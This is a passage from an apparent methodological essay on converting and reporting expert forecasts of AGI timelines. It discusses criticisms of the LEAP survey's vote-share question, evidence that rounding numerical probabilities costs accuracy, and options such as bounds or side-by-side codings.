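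Yarrow Bouchard (2025) made three criticisms in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. First, the options included nothing below "slow", so a 2030 with very little progress would still match the slow scenario. The 28% therefore can't be the chance that the scenario comes true. Second, the slow scenario was ambitious enough that it might have led respondents to expect fast progress. Third, a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

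titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the third criticism with numbers. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks that "rapid" would be the panel's most common answer with a probability of 90% if progress had been rapid and 20% if it hadn't. The chance that "rapid" comes first is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. Even a question about the chance of a winning vote would therefore overstate this expert's belief by 13 points, and the survey asked for a share of the votes instead.

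For the share, the calculation looks similar. Let p be the expert's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress had been rapid, and b the share that would choose it anyway. The expected share s is

s = p · a + (1 − p) · b, so p = (s − b) / (a − b)

An answer of 23% can then come from very different beliefs.

| Panel choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | If it isn't | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
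|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

If we assume only that at least half the panel would recognise rapid progress, the expert's own probability could be from 0 to 46%, a range about 29 times as wide as the published interval. The interval describes the average predicted share, but the report's readers wanted to know the expert's probability.

The calculation also assumes that everyone answered the question as written, which is doubtful. The question and its scenarios filled about three and a half pages. titotal reports that one respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted misreading it. In the same report, Murphy and colleagues excluded a question about AI teaching tools because of "substantial misinterpretation".

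One of the report's authors replied under Bouchard's post in a personal capacity. The author agreed that the description of the results should include "best matching", but at first defended calling them probabilities. The author argued that no objective test can settle which scenario came true, and that asking people to predict their peers' verdict gives the institute something to score and reward. On the choice of scenarios, the author pointed out that some panelists thought the slow one had already happened. Ezra Karger, another of the authors, told titotal that the panel as a whole deserves more trust than any one expert, and that even a panelist who would call progress rapid whatever happened could usefully forecast the others' votes. Karger also objected that the report had five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence, and that this point did not affect them much.

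These are good reasons for asking the question, but they don't justify calling the answer a probability. The rest of the report didn't depend on the question, as titotal accepted. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the wording to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario. That description is accurate, but it doesn't give a value for F(2030).

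titotal's remedy is to ask several questions: how likely each scenario is, which answer the panel will most often give, and what share would agree if a given scenario had come true. The first would reveal the expert's belief, and the institute could score the others. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for timelines for the rapid scenario, which is closer to what a converter needs.

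Bouchard also pointed to an earlier survey by the institute in which the estimates depended heavily on the answer format. People gave a median of 5% when asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when asked for a "1 in X" chance and given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. The report's author replied, fairly, that this reflects the special difficulty of measuring very small probabilities. But a sampling interval around either median would not have shown how much the estimate depended on the format.

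### The case for numbers

None of this makes words a better way to forecast. The best evidence for numbers comes from *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which used 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Participants gave numerical probabilities for events that later happened or didn't.

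Friedman and colleagues tested how much accuracy forecasts lose when rounded. They divided the probability scale into ranges, including the seven that American intelligence analysts use for terms like "likely". They then replaced each forecast with a single value for its range and compared the accuracy of the rounded and original numbers. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The loss didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or one particular scoring rule.

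The arithmetic of scoring shows why. A common score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the right probability is p and someone reports r, the average penalty rises by

(r − p)²

On the American scale, "likely" covers 55 to 80%. Rounding a well-founded 78% to the midpoint, 67.5%, adds 0.011 to the expected Brier score. With seven equal ranges and forecasts spread evenly across them, rounding adds an average of (1/7)²/12, or 0.0017. These increases are small, but they recur on every question.

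Misreading a word adds a larger penalty than rounding does. If a speaker means 60% by "likely" and a converter records 75%, the added penalty is 0.15², or 0.0225, about thirteen times the average penalty from rounding to seven ranges. This assumes that the speaker's own probability is right. A converter therefore gains much more by finding out what the speaker meant than by keeping an extra digit.

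The tournament result applies only partly to AGI claims. It is a good reason to ask speakers for numbers and to record them unrounded, so if D had said 12% instead of 10%, a converter should record 12%. But the tournament participants chose their own digits, and those digits reflected some of their knowledge. When a converter turns "likely" into 73%, the 3 comes from people who took an online quiz, so rounding to 70% or 75% loses nothing the speaker knew.

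The time horizon is a further problem. The tournament asked about events in the near future, so Friedman and colleagues could check hundreds of thousands of forecasts against outcomes. They found that short horizons didn't drive the result, but that finding applies only within this limited span. Nobody has a comparable record for forecasts decades ahead, so nobody can test in the same way whether the difference between 10% and 12% by 2050 reflects real knowledge.

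### Ways of reporting the result

Here are the five claims, each reported in five ways. The percentiles come from the same lognormal curves used for the 27% and 41% pools.

| Way of reporting | Result |
|---|---|
| Bounds | 12–62% by the end of 2030 |
| Two codings side by side | 27% or 41% by the end of 2030 |
| Two percentiles for each coding | 20% by spring 2030 and 80% by early 2048, or 20% by late 2028 and 80% by 2042 |
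| Rounded values | Roughly 25–40% by the end of 2030 |
| Leaving out C | Bounds of 15–52.5%, with codings of 21% and 29% |

Bounds are the safest choice when people disagree about what a speaker meant, because anyone who accepts the readings has to accept the range. But bounds are often too wide to guide a decision. A reader may also take the middle of the range, 37%, as the best estimate, although the method gives no reason to prefer it.

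Side-by-side codings are easier to use and show which conclusions depend on the converter. Here both codings give AGI by the end of 2030 less than an even chance, but the bounds allow 62%, so the two codings are not limits on the probability. Some survey researchers already report results this way. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart write that between 38 and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, "depending on how we asked". This takes slightly more words than a single figure, but readers learn immediately that the wording of the question affected the result.

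Reporting two percentiles works well for people who supplied at least two, such as D, whose 10% and 50% dates need no conversion. For B, the second percentile would come entirely from the converter's choice of width, so reporting it as B's view would add false precision while seeming to remove it.

Rounding is the easiest remedy but also the weakest. It keeps readers from reading meaning into the difference between 40% and 41%, but "about 40%" still leaves out the coding that gave 27%. Rounding works best with a second coding or a range.

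Leaving out C cuts the gap between the two codings from 14 points to about 8. But dropping a speaker from an average assumes that this person agrees with the average of the others. That may be acceptable for a sentence that rules out only a zero chance. Dropping speakers as a general rule is risky, because a converter who kept only numerical forecasts for 2030 would keep only D and report 10%, which is one person's opinion. Epoch AI's review had a similar problem when its format rule excluded one of the earliest forecasts.

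Each range needs a label saying what it covers, because the same survey can produce several kinds. In a survey by Murphy and colleagues, the experts' median forecast was that autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030. The middle half of the experts' own medians ran from 10 to 40%. Adding each expert's uncertainty about their own forecast widened this range to about 7 to 46%. Across all the questions that let experts express such uncertainty, it accounted for 49% of the total variation, and disagreement between experts accounted for the rest.

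Adamczewski shows disagreement on a chart by shading the area that contains the middle half of the surveyed researchers' curves. A chart of converted claims would need a second band for the range of defensible codings, because the first band shows only how much people differ once someone has decided what each of them meant.
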